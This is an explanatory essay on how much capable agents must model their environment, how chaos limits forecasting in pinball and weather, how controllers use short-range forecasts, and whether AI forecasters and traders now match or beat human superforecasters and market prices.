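Requiring competence at every goal is still a strong assumption. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of test goals, and allows it to act at random. The goals are bets like the one with the red and blue buttons. Regret is how far the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible rate, as a fraction of that best rate.

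Suppose one button gives a 75% chance of success and the other 25%. An agent that presses the worse button with probability w succeeds with probability 0.75 − 0.5w, so its regret, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is 2w/3. If its regret is 3%, it presses the worse button 4.5% of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore usually choose correctly on any bet that isn't close to even. Adding up these choices over all values of k gives an estimate of each transition probability.

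Nayebi's bound contains a parameter for how far from even a bet must be to count. With one convenient setting, the average error is at most

1.73/√n + 1.5d,

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Here n is the number of attempts in each goal and d is the average regret. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 1%, the first two terms add up to about 3 percentage points. Longer goals reduce the first term but not the second, because an agent that does well on average could still be wrong about every goal involving one particular transition.

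Nayebi also has results on what an agent must remember when it sees only part of its environment. For example, a robot might see identical corridors on two floors. Turning left leads to a charger 75% of the time on one floor and 25% on the other. When the robot has to bet on whether turning left will lead to a charger, it can be right 75% of the time if it remembers which floor it is on, but only half the time on average if it doesn't. An agent with low regret must therefore remember any difference in its past that would reverse a confident bet.

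Bets at even odds don't show how confident the agent should be, since a 60% chance and a 90% chance lead to the same choice. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known chances of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced and an agent with no regret, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

More surprisingly, Cifuentes finds that under partial observation, the agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities even when every state looks the same to it, as long as its goals refer to the true states of the environment. The agent can reach such a goal without knowing that it has done so. The result depends on unlimited time, which lets the agent reach any state by moving at random, and Cifuentes warns that it might fail if delays counted against the agent. If the goals refer only to what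 the agent can observe, it doesn't need to know the underlying environment. Nayebi's bets are about observations, so they may be a better guide to what a real agent has to learn.

### Which tasks does the agent have to do well?

The two groups of theorems are compatible because they require low regret on different tasks. The grower with one type of cover only has to know whether the probability of frost is above 30%. If she had to make the right decision whatever her covers cost, she would need to know the exact probability, 20%. If she also grew hay, she would also have to predict rain.

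Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value equivalent models shrinks in the same way. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in Richens and colleagues' experiment, a model contains 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Many combinations of these probabilities give the right averages for a single function v, but only the true probabilities give the right averages for every action and 20 functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

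A long task doesn't have the same effect by itself. A game of Go can last hundreds of moves, but the only goal is to win, so the agent's model can omit anything that never affects who wins. The goals in Richens and colleagues' proof refer to each transition separately, so every transition matters to some goal. Deeper goals make the estimates more precise, because repeated attempts reveal smaller differences in probability, much as a wider range of prices would for the grower.

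However competent an agent is, it can ignore the colour of a door if none of its goals depend on it. Nayebi writes that "necessity is task-relative", and for a real agent the relevant tasks are the ones it will face. The theorems can't establish how varied those tasks will be. Richens and colleagues argue that training an agent for a wide range of real tasks will be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. This follows if the tasks resemble the goals in their proof, but many useful agents may never face such a demanding range of tasks.

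Even if the observer recovers every transition probability exactly, it still can't answer some questions. Suppose two medicines each cure half of all patients. An agent could know this and choose perfectly between them for every goal, but the probabilities don't show whether a patient cured by the first would also have recovered with the second. Nayebi proves that answering such counterfactual questions generally requires further assumptions about what causes each outcome.

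### Predicting in coarser terms

The theorems take the list of states as given, but an agent can often choose how finely to describe its surroundings. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004) that this choice can determine whether a system is predictable. They studied cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The physicist Stephen Wolfram had argued that some automata are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to run them step by step.

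The automaton rule 146 shows how a coarser description can help. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes white. From a random start, the rule produces an irregular pattern that looks hard to predict.

Suppose an observer divides the row into groups of three cells, looks only at every third step, and records only whether each group is completely black. Three adjacent black cells can arise only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, and therefore from nine three steps earlier. So a group is completely black exactly when it and its two neighbors were completely black at the previous look. To predict a group 100 looks ahead, the observer only has to check whether it and the 100 groups on each side are completely black now, without working through the 300 steps between.

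Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for most of the 256 automata of this type, including rule 110. Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, so there is no general shortcut for predicting it in full detail. Some of its behaviour is still predictable in coarser terms.

A predictable description isn't always useful. From a random start, rule 146 soon leaves hardly any completely black groups, so the coarse forecast is nearly always that a group won't be completely black. That forecast would be enough for an agent whose payoff depended on completely black groups, but almost useless to one betting on the colour of a single cell.

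## What can an agent do with a system it cannot forecast far ahead?

Many payoffs depend on details that a coarser description leaves out. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that nobody can forecast such details for long. An agent may still gain an advantage if it can act again before each forecast becomes too inaccurate to help. Advantage here means a higher expected payoff than the agent would get with no forecast.

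### Twelve bounces

In an article for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger uses pinball to show how quickly errors grow. In his simplified game, a ball rolls without friction among three round disks arranged in a triangle. The player launches the ball and can't touch it afterwards. The aim is to make it bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit slightly different points on its curved edge. If the disk has radius R, the edge faces directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R at those two points. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. When they have travelled a distance L to the next disk, the gap between them is at least

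(2L/R) × d.

With a radius of 2 cm and a distance of 5 cm, the gap grows fivefold at every bounce. If the player could position the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, her uncertainty after 12 bounces would be 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so she couldn't predict whether the ball would hit the next disk or miss it.

Better measurement helps little. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would let her forecast about three bounces. One a thousand times more accurate would add only about four more, because the error grows about fivefold with each bounce and 5⁴ is 625. Heninger and Johnson call this a logarithmic return, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also limits how much precision can help. Measuring the ball's position more exactly than the width of an atom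 would make its velocity less certain, and the forecast would fail after a similar number of bounces.

Heninger's calculation understates the player's difficulty because it leaves out errors in the ball's speed and direction, and any flaws in the disks or the board.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Meteorologists have long held that a particular day's weather can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

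The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who is better known for the idea, made a stronger argument in 1969. In pinball, each thousandfold improvement in measurement lets you predict the same number of additional bounces. In Lorenz's account of the atmosphere, errors in small features grow much faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added a week, the second half a week, the third a quarter of a week and so on, together they would never add more than two weeks.

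Critics have since argued that Lorenz's model left out too much of the atmosphere to quantify the limit, and he came to agree. Vonich and Hakim cite newer simulations that give slightly longer limits. In one, cutting today's measurement errors by 90% would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In others, errors stopped growing after about 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them.

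Vonich and Hakim tried a different approach with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model trained on records from 1979 to 2015. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran the model forward from a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere and compared the forecast with the weather that followed. They then changed the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. The changes were about as large as typical errors in such reconstructions.

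The forecast error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% for every starting time. For 61 of the starting times, the forecasts were fitted to 32 days of weather and, by a common standard, stayed useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing how the weather later developed. Vonich and Hakim argue that the result is still evidence against the two-week limit. If errors in small features ruined every forecast after two weeks, they reason, no starting state should have worked for a month. They conclude that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for at least a month.

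That conclusion depends on whether they corrected the starting state or compensated for mistakes in GraphCast. When they gave the adjusted starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on the fourth day, when GraphCast's was 62%. So at least part of the adjustment suited only GraphCast.

A follow-up experiment gave them more reason for doubt. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 forecasts. This reduced errors over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting state and 80% when they adjusted both. Even a correction with 1,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.004% as many as the model contains, cut the error at day ten by 71%.

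They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's forecasts then improved by 21%, up from 14% without this requirement, but GraphCast's improved by only 31% instead of 79%. Some of the original improvement therefore carries over to a second model, although the two models could share some errors.

Vonich and Hakim now write that they are less sure their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they can't separate real correction from overfitting. A model is overfitted when it matches one set of data so closely that it predicts other data poorly. The two-week limit is less certain than it once seemed, but they have not shown that anyone could forecast a particular day's weather a month in advance.

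Even if a suitable starting state exists, finding it beforehand would be extremely hard. In GraphCast, small errors double about once a day, which would multiply them by about a billion in 30 days. The same sensitivity probably helps explain why Vonich and Hakim could fit the past so well, since someone who already knows the outcome needs only tiny changes to the starting state to reach it.

### Does a short horizon limit skill?

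Heninger and Johnson think chaos puts low ceilings on some abilities, and Heninger gives pinball as an example. He argues that without a prediction, a player can't plan a strategy that works consistently. This is correct for the game he defines, where nobody can plan for more than about 12 bounces because the player can't touch the ball after the launch and the score is the number of bounces.

Real pinball machines have flippers, and Heninger points out that professionals use them to catch the ball and then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. This keeps the ball away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic, so players need to predict only one trip around the ramp for each shot.

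A professional who loses the ball on 2% of these shots will make 50 shots on average before she loses it. At 1% she will make 100, and at 0.1% she will make 1,000. Halving her error rate doubles her score, whereas measuring the disks a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by four bounces.

Heninger thinks this supports his view, since players avoid the chaotic parts of the board because they can't do well there. Critics reply that the score is what matters and that he hasn't shown any limit on it. They add that his argument doesn't depend on the figure of 12 bounces, because he could have drawn the same conclusion from 13 or 120.

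The critics are right about pinball, but their reply depends on the machine having a safe place to hold the ball, a ramp that scores well and flippers that can reach both. A designer could change any of these, and Heninger guesses that some machines release extra balls after a few trips up the ramp so that the game becomes chaotic again. His calculation limits how well an agent can do only when success depends on the exact course of the chaotic motion and the agent can't intervene. The professionals' success shows that this limit can disappear when either condition fails, but not that an agent can always make one of them fail.

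An agent that can do neither may have to rely on the statistics of the system, as an insurer does with storms. Heninger and Johnson warn that the statistics can be unpredictable too. Some chaotic systems are non-stationary, so the odds change unpredictably. Others are multistable, so they settle into one of several patterns depending on how they start.

### Steering with small corrections

Sometimes an agent can't avoid the chaotic region but can nudge the system while it is there. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for controlling chaos with small, well-timed pushes. The method requires the agent to forecast only one step ahead.

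Suppose a laser flickers so that a pulse of brightness x, measured as a share of the maximum, is followed by one of brightness 4x(1 − x). From most starting points the brightness varies irregularly, and small errors double with each pulse on average. A pulse of exactly 0.75 would repeat for ever, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, but this balance is unstable. If one pulse is 0.003 too bright, the next is about 0.006 too dim and the one after that about 0.012 too bright. Within about ten pulses, the brightness could be almost anything.

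An engineer wants a steady 0.75 and has a dial that can raise or lower the factor of 4 by at most 1%. She can proceed as follows:

1. She finds an unstable orbit, which is a state or a cycle of states that the system would repeat for ever if nothing disturbed it. Chaotic systems usually contain a great many, so she can choose the one she likes best. Here it is the steady 0.75.
2. She builds a local model from past pulses that were close to 0.75. It needs only two numbers. The difference from 0.75 doubles and changes sign with each pulse, and raising the factor by 0.01 makes the next pulse about 0.0019 brighter.
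3. She waits. The largest change she can make to the factor, 0.04, shifts the next pulse by 0.0075. This can cancel a difference of up to 0.00375, so she does nothing until a pulse comes that close to 0.75. On average she will wait a few hundred pulses.
4. She makes a correction. If the pulse is at 0.753, she raises the factor from 4 to 4.032, and the next pulse comes out at 0.7499 instead of 0.744.
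5. She repeats this at every pulse. The second correction is less than a thirtieth of the first, because the difference has almost gone. After that she only has to cancel new disturbances.

In systems with more variables, the distance from the orbit often shrinks on its own in some directions. The engineer then only has to push the system onto one of these directions, and its own motion brings it to the orbit. Later in 1990, William Ditto, S. N. Rauseo and Mark Spano used the method on a real system, a metal ribbon that bent chaotically in a changing magnetic field.

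The engineer can hold the laser steady without knowing its equation or how it behaves far from 0.75, and without very accurate measurements. Suppose she can measure brightness only to within 0.001. A forecast from one such measurement is useless after about nine pulses, because the error will have grown roughly five-hundredfold. But she can use the same instrument to hold the laser steady for as long as she likes. Each correction leaves the next pulse off by at most about 0.002, and she measures that pulse too, so the errors don't build up.

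### When steering fails

If the engineer's dial could change the factor by only 0.5%, pulses would come close enough half as often, so she would wait about twice as long. Random disturbances cause more trouble. One that shifts a pulse by more than she can cancel will send the laser back into its irregular flickering, and she will have to wait until another pulse comes close enough.

Delay also makes steering harder. If each measurement reaches her one pulse late, she has to forecast the current pulse from it, which doubles her error, so she would need an instrument twice as accurate to keep control. Each further pulse of delay doubles the required accuracy again, so with a delay of ten pulses she would need an instrument about a thousand times as accurate. If she treated a measurement one pulse old as current, she would do worse than by leaving the laser alone, because the difference from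 0.75 would grow about 2.7-fold with each pulse instead of doubling.

Poor observation has a similar effect even without delay. With this dial, she needs to measure brightness to within about 0.0012, because a larger error may sometimes require a correction bigger than the dial allows. In a system with many variables, she may be unable to observe some that matter.

These problems combine in the atmosphere. A small push today could greatly change the weather in three weeks, but to choose the right push, someone would have to forecast its effect, and the observations aren't good enough for that. Vonich and Hakim could choose the right adjustments because they were working on past weather, whose outcome they already knew.

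Steering is also impossible when an agent can make only one decision. A player who can't touch the ball after launching it has to forecast its whole run, and a farmer who can't change crops between spring and the harvest has to forecast the whole season.

### Short-range or long-range forecasts?

Most decisions fall somewhere between the laser and the farmer's crop. The agent can change course, but doing so takes a lot of resources, and a sudden change takes more than a gradual one. A long-range forecast might then be valuable even if she will get better ones later, because it gives her time to change gradually.

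The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen built a model to find out how much this matters. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, consider an agent who chooses a number X in every period, such as how many hectares to irrigate. The best choice for that period is θ, which depends on conditions she can't control. She loses

½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − previous X)².

The first part is the cost of being badly adapted to current conditions. The second is the cost of adjusting, scaled by α. Because the change is squared, moving ten hectares at once costs ten times as much as moving one hectare in each of ten periods.

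Each period, the agent receives new forecasts of θ for all future periods. A forecast's accuracy depends only on how far ahead it reaches. Millner and Heyen measure accuracy by precision, one divided by the variance of the forecast's error. An agent who receives a ten-period forecast today will receive a nine-period forecast of the same conditions next period, then an eight-period one, and so on.

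They prove that the agent's best choice is a weighted average of her previous choice and the values of θ she expects. The weight on θ shrinks by a constant factor for each period further ahead. Suppose α is 3, which they consider fairly large, and she values each period's payoff at 95% of the one before. Her previous choice then gets 58% of the weight, the current θ 19%, the next 11% and the one after that 6%. The θ ten periods ahead gets less than 0.05%.

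These weights describe how she should use her forecasts, but not which forecasts she should most want to improve. If Millner and Heyen consider a tiny improvement at each range separately, three effects matter:

- A forecast of a more distant period concerns payoffs that the agent values less.
- She usually knows less about distant periods to begin with, so a little information about them reduces her uncertainty more.
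- An earlier warning can improve more of the choices she makes along the way.

The second and third effects favour long-range forecasts. If uncertainty grows quickly enough with distance, the longest forecasts look the most valuable of all.

This comparison ignores the better forecasts the agent will receive later. To include them, Millner and Heyen suppose that she has a fixed total precision to divide among forecasts of different ranges. In their main calculations, she gives most of it to forecasts one to four periods ahead and, even when adjusting is very expensive, hardly any to forecasts more than ten periods ahead. She favors short-range forecasts because a good one tells her about current conditions and also corrects the mistakes in earlier long-range forecasts.

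*Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021), the published version, reaches the same general conclusion, that short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability even when adjustment costs and long-run uncertainty are large.

"Short" depends on how often the forecasts are updated. One period is the time between updates, so ten periods could be ten days for a daily weather forecast or two and a half years for a quarterly inflation forecast. The division of precision also doesn't account for the resources needed to make forecasts accurate. Long-range accuracy might still be worth pursuing if it required very few resources.

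Other assumptions limit where the result applies. Choosing ten hectares too many is exactly as bad as choosing ten too few, and the agent does equally well in any conditions it has adapted to. Conditions in different periods are independent, so learning about one period doesn't help predict the next. The agent's choices don't affect the conditions. Millner and Heyen therefore think the model suits a town's adaptation to climate change better than global efforts to limit it.

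The agent can also always adjust at some finite cost. If a town had to decide once and for all where to build a reservoir, forecasts made after the decision couldn't help it, just as they couldn't help the farmer choosing a crop. Millner and Heyen agree that such one-shot decisions benefit from forecasts that reach as far ahead as the consequences do.

### How far ahead should a controller look?

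Engineers face the same question when they design controllers for robots, power systems and data centres. They often use model predictive control. At each step, the controller uses forecasts of the next few steps to find the best plan, carries out only the first action, and then plans again with new information.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, worked out how much each additional step of forecast helps a controller. They studied linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the controller's action, plus an outside disturbance. The controller's penalty grows with the square of its distance from the target and the square of its actions. The controller knows exactly how the system works and has perfect forecasts of the disturbances for a limited number of steps ahead.

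A drone is trying to hover over a mark. Every second, a random gust typically moves it one metre, in either direction with equal probability. The controller's penalty is the square of the drone's distance from the mark plus the square of the correction it makes. Yu and colleagues' formula gives the average penalty per second for a drone that knows the next few gusts. The last column multiplies the penalty for corrections by a hundred.

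| Gusts known in advance | Cost with cheap corrections | Cost with expensive corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 10.51 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 9.51 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 8.69 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 8.02 |
| 15 | 0.45 | 5.27 |
| All | 0.45 | 4.99 |

When corrections carry a small penalty, a forecast of the next two gusts brings the controller's total penalty within 6% of what it would be with perfect foresight. Forecasting each further gust is worth about 15% as much as forecasting the one before. A gust ten seconds away hardly matters now, because the controller will have plenty of time to deal with it. When corrections carry a large penalty, the controller has to start earlier, so the benefit of looking further ahead falls more slowly, though still exponentially. Each further gust is then worth 82% as much as the one before, and the controller needs a forecast of the next 15 gusts to come equally close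 to perfect foresight.

Yu and colleagues prove that the benefit falls at least exponentially in every system of this kind, even if an adversary chooses the disturbances. It can fall faster. For example, if the wind blows equally hard from one side all day and the controller doesn't know which side, forecasts after the first add no information.

They also measure regret, which is how much a controller's total penalty exceeds that of a controller with perfect foresight. The number of forecasts needed to keep regret below a fixed limit grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. For the drone with lightly penalized corrections, knowing only four gusts ahead adds less than one unit to the total penalty over 1,000 seconds compared with perfect foresight, apart from a fixed amount at the end of the flight. For a flight a thousand times as long, the controller needs to know about eight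 gusts ahead to stay within the same limit. It needs so few because it keeps correcting for each gust, which makes the gust's effect shrink exponentially, whereas the uncorrected errors in pinball grow exponentially with each bounce.

*On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2021) extends the analysis to forecasts that contain errors, as real ones do. Its upper limit on regret has two parts, one that falls exponentially as the controller looks further ahead and one that grows with the errors in its forecasts. The weight on an error falls exponentially with how far ahead the forecast reaches, so bad long-range forecasts do much less harm than bad short-range ones. This helps the controller because long-range forecasts tend to be the least accurate.

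A controller may still do better by ignoring its worst forecasts. *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information* (2020) gives a rule for systems with a single variable. Let F be the share of a deviation that remains after one step of control. To get the best guarantee on its cost, *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information* (2020) finds, the controller should use only forecasts whose error, relative to the disturbance, is below

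(1 − F)/(1 + F).

For the drone whose corrections take little effort, F is 0.38, so it should use forecasts with errors of up to about 45%. When corrections take a lot of effort, F is 0.90 and the limit is 5%. So the drone that would benefit most from long-range forecasts also needs the most accurate ones. However, the rule minimises an upper bound on the worst case. A controller with information about how reliable its forecasts are might do better on average by giving the weaker ones less weight instead of ignoring them.

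*Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (2022) extends this kind of guarantee to nonlinear systems and to controllers with limits, such as a maximum thrust. The guarantee holds only if the forecast errors are small enough and the controller looks far enough ahead. These conditions matter most for chaotic systems, which are never linear, and for weak actuators like the engineer's dial.

The controller's model of its own actions may be wrong too. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) considers a planner that compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted score. If every predicted score is within 3 points of the true one, the chosen plan will score at most 6 points below the best plan. The gap reaches 6 when the two plans have the same predicted score, but the chosen plan scores 3 points lower than predicted and the best plan would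 have scored 3 points higher.

A low average error does not guarantee that a planner will choose a good plan. A planner could predict the costs of 999 plans perfectly but underestimate the cost of the thousandth so badly that it chose that plan over better ones. Conversely, a planner that overestimated every cost by 50 would have a large average error but still choose the best plan.

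## How much better than people must an AI predict to gain an advantage?

A trader's profit from a forecast depends on what her rivals know, whereas a drone that uses forecasts to hold its place in gusty wind flies just as well when other drones have good forecasts too. Suppose a share pays $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise, and its price is $0.50. A trader who correctly believes that the event has a 53% chance expects to get back $0.53 for every $0.50 she spends, a 6% return before fees. If other traders reach the same forecast first and bid the price up to $0.53, she expects to gain nothing, even though her forecast is just as accurate. If they stop at $0.52, she expects to gain about 2%.

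An agent's advantage over rivals depends on how much better its forecasts are than theirs. An edge of three percentage points can make a trader rich if she can bet often and reinvest, so an AI wouldn't have to predict much better than people to benefit. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will have even a small edge in the contests that matter most.

### Do long plans reward better forecasters?

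In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI would have little or no advantage over people in long-term strategy. They expect AI to excel at work that people can check quickly, such as programs, or bridge designs that engineers can test before anyone builds them. But nobody can tell whether a company's ten-year strategy is good until the company has followed it, and its results depend on a great many people, each hard to predict. Barak and Edelman therefore think that even the best forecast of those results soon becomes no better than a simple rule of thumb, and that a cleverer forecaster then predicts no better than a less clever one.

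They also point out that the AI's rivals will be people with AI help. They imagine two firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. The second firm's only advantage is what its AI chief executive can foresee that a person with AI advisers can't.

Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues compared across occupations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, economists 1.0, and lawyers and judges 0.9. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Yet those chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that fast information processing, which they see as AI's main potential strength, matters less in jobs that require long-range decisions. If it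 were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

The Swedish scores are weak evidence for this. Doctors don't come from the top 0.1% either, but few people would conclude that cognitive skill is unimportant in medicine. The heads of large companies scored almost as high as lawyers, and much higher than the heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees, who were only 0.4 above average. Critics add that experience matters a lot in such jobs, that companies don't always choose the best candidate, and that a single test misses many kinds of ability.

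AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) offers another explanation. Companies may accept a slightly lower score to get something else they need, such as charisma. The paper also corrects the argument about rules of thumb. Finding the best rule for an unpredictable system can be very difficult, so the skill needed for the best possible performance may not fall as the horizon lengthens, although the benefit of each additional bit of intelligence does. On this view, Barak and Edelman have shown that the margin may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero.

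### Growth that hasn't settled down

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, objected to the use of chaos theory. In many chaotic systems, such as the weather, the starting state matters less and less over time, until only roughly fixed long-run odds remain. But economic output and technology have been growing for a long time and haven't yet settled into a stationary pattern. A planner can see that owning more factories and better technology by 2040 would help, without foreseeing any particular day that year. Growth must eventually reach physical limits, but Kosoy thinks humanity is far enough from them to leave AI plenty of room for better long-term planning.

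Barak replied that a simple rule can capture the lasting trend, while the rest becomes noise over a long period, so a more complex forecast still adds little. Kosoy doubted that the world divides so neatly. Kosoy argued that fast and slow processes affect one another, and that a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what to do today.

Neither of them had data to settle this. Kosoy's objection shows that unpredictable details aren't enough to make long-term planning useless. But rivals also know that growth will continue, so to gain an advantage, the AI would have to be better than they are at working out which investments lead to growth.

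An AI might also win a long contest without forecasting far ahead. A company with slightly better forecasts each month could correct its course as it went and build up a large lead over ten years. But Barak and Edelman's human-led firm would also have AI forecasts, so the AI-run firm would be ahead only to the extent that needing a person to understand and approve each decision made the human-led firm's decisions slower or worse.

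### Are human forecasters already near the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, rather than something like a separate species. They believe that much of the error in forecasts of human affairs is irreducible and that trained people are already close to the lowest error possible. They therefore predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

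Even if they are right about the limit, a small gap in accuracy can be worth a lot. Tournaments often grade forecasters by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the best anyone can do is give an event a 53% chance. The best possible forecast then has an expected score of 0.2491, and a market price stuck at 0.50 scores less than 0.4% worse. A trader who buys at that price still expects to make 6%.

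Such a small gap is also hard to detect. On questions like this one, the better forecaster would need to answer about 4,400 independent questions to be two standard errors ahead.

Ordinary forecasters, at least, seem far from the limit. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, compared them with superforecasters, the most accurate people in the field. Superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters predicting 60 days ahead. The study doesn't show how much better than a superforecaster anyone could be.

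*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have already disproved or soon will. Whether this is true of the forecasting prediction depends on which people the AI has to beat.

### AI forecasters against people

Several early claims that AI could beat the best human forecasters came from tests on past events. Such tests are easy to run, but a model may have learned the outcome from its training data or may find it on a web page written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this risk as a reason to distrust these claims. In one of the tests it reviews, on 177 past questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, a model had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd had 0.0952 (lower is better). Without an adjustment to its stated probabilities, the model scored 0.0999, which was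 worse than the crowd.

Live contests are more reliable because nobody knows the answers yet. When Metaculus (2026) launched a continuous comparison called FutureEval in February, people were still ahead. Metaculus projected that AI would pass its community of forecasters by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. According to *FutureEval spring results*, the professionals as a team still beat the bots, although two bots scored slightly higher than one of the professionals.

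Metaculus also runs a seasonal forecasting cup for both people and AI systems. In the spring 2026 cup, which had about fifty questions, people took the top two places and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third. In the next cup, which ended on September 5th, an AI won for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Entrants forecast such things as the price of Brent crude oil and whether US states or EU countries would restrict the building of data centres. They earned the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest.

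A win in one cup doesn't prove much about skill. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 70% on every question while a rival says 60%. The first forecaster would need around 340 questions to be two standard errors ahead on the Brier score, and with hundreds of entrants, a lucky entrant can easily finish above a more skilled one. The Hindustan Times adds that the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best, and that the cup covers only four months. But luck is a less likely explanation for three AI systems finishing in the top five than it would be for one.

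Superforecasters provide a more demanding comparison on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices (Epoch AI). In 2025, superforecasters led every AI model with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). By July 2026, the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity here means that the scores are too close to tell apart statistically (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

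Good Judgment disputes this, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on how scores are adjusted for difficulty. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters also complain that many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps more than judgement. They add that with so many AI entrants, one would eventually match the human score by chance.

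These are good objections to any claim that AI beats the best human teams. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams, so it hasn't failed yet. But in the cup, people and AI answered the same questions at the same time, so most of Good Judgment's objections don't apply. Together, the two results make it likely that the best AI systems now predict about as well as a very good individual over a few months.

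### AI forecasters against market prices

A trader has to beat the market price rather than any particular person. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current price for each market question, so an entrant could match the market by copying it. Dominus (2026) reports in a forum post, *The copier line*, that as of 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price. None had beaten it by more than chance would explain in so many comparisons. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the median of the superforecasters.

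A forecaster can score worse than the market price and still know something the market doesn't, if it makes its mistakes on different questions than the market does. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from a group called Vaticinus Research, tests for such knowledge using 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It reports that leading AI models added almost no information to the price and that larger models did no better. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much.

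Some AI developers nonetheless report large profits. They can bet only on questions where they think the market price is wrong, so they don't have to beat it on every question. The startup FutureSearch did this on the prediction market Kalshi, and its initial 100,000 dollars grew by 6% between June and September. One of Preseen's developers turned 35 dollars into 1.94 million in seven months, which is nearly 16 doublings. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and nobody has counted the AI traders who lost their money, so it is a poor guide to what a typical AI trader earns. FutureSearch reports a smaller gain, but that could also be luck, since it covers only a few months.

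If AI systems find mistakes in prices, they will also correct them. Veniamin Veselovsky, one of Preseen's founders, expects AI to dominate prediction markets soon and leave little profit for ordinary traders without expensive tools (Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*). The price would then reflect the best AI systems' predictions, and a trader's AI would need to predict better than other AIs.

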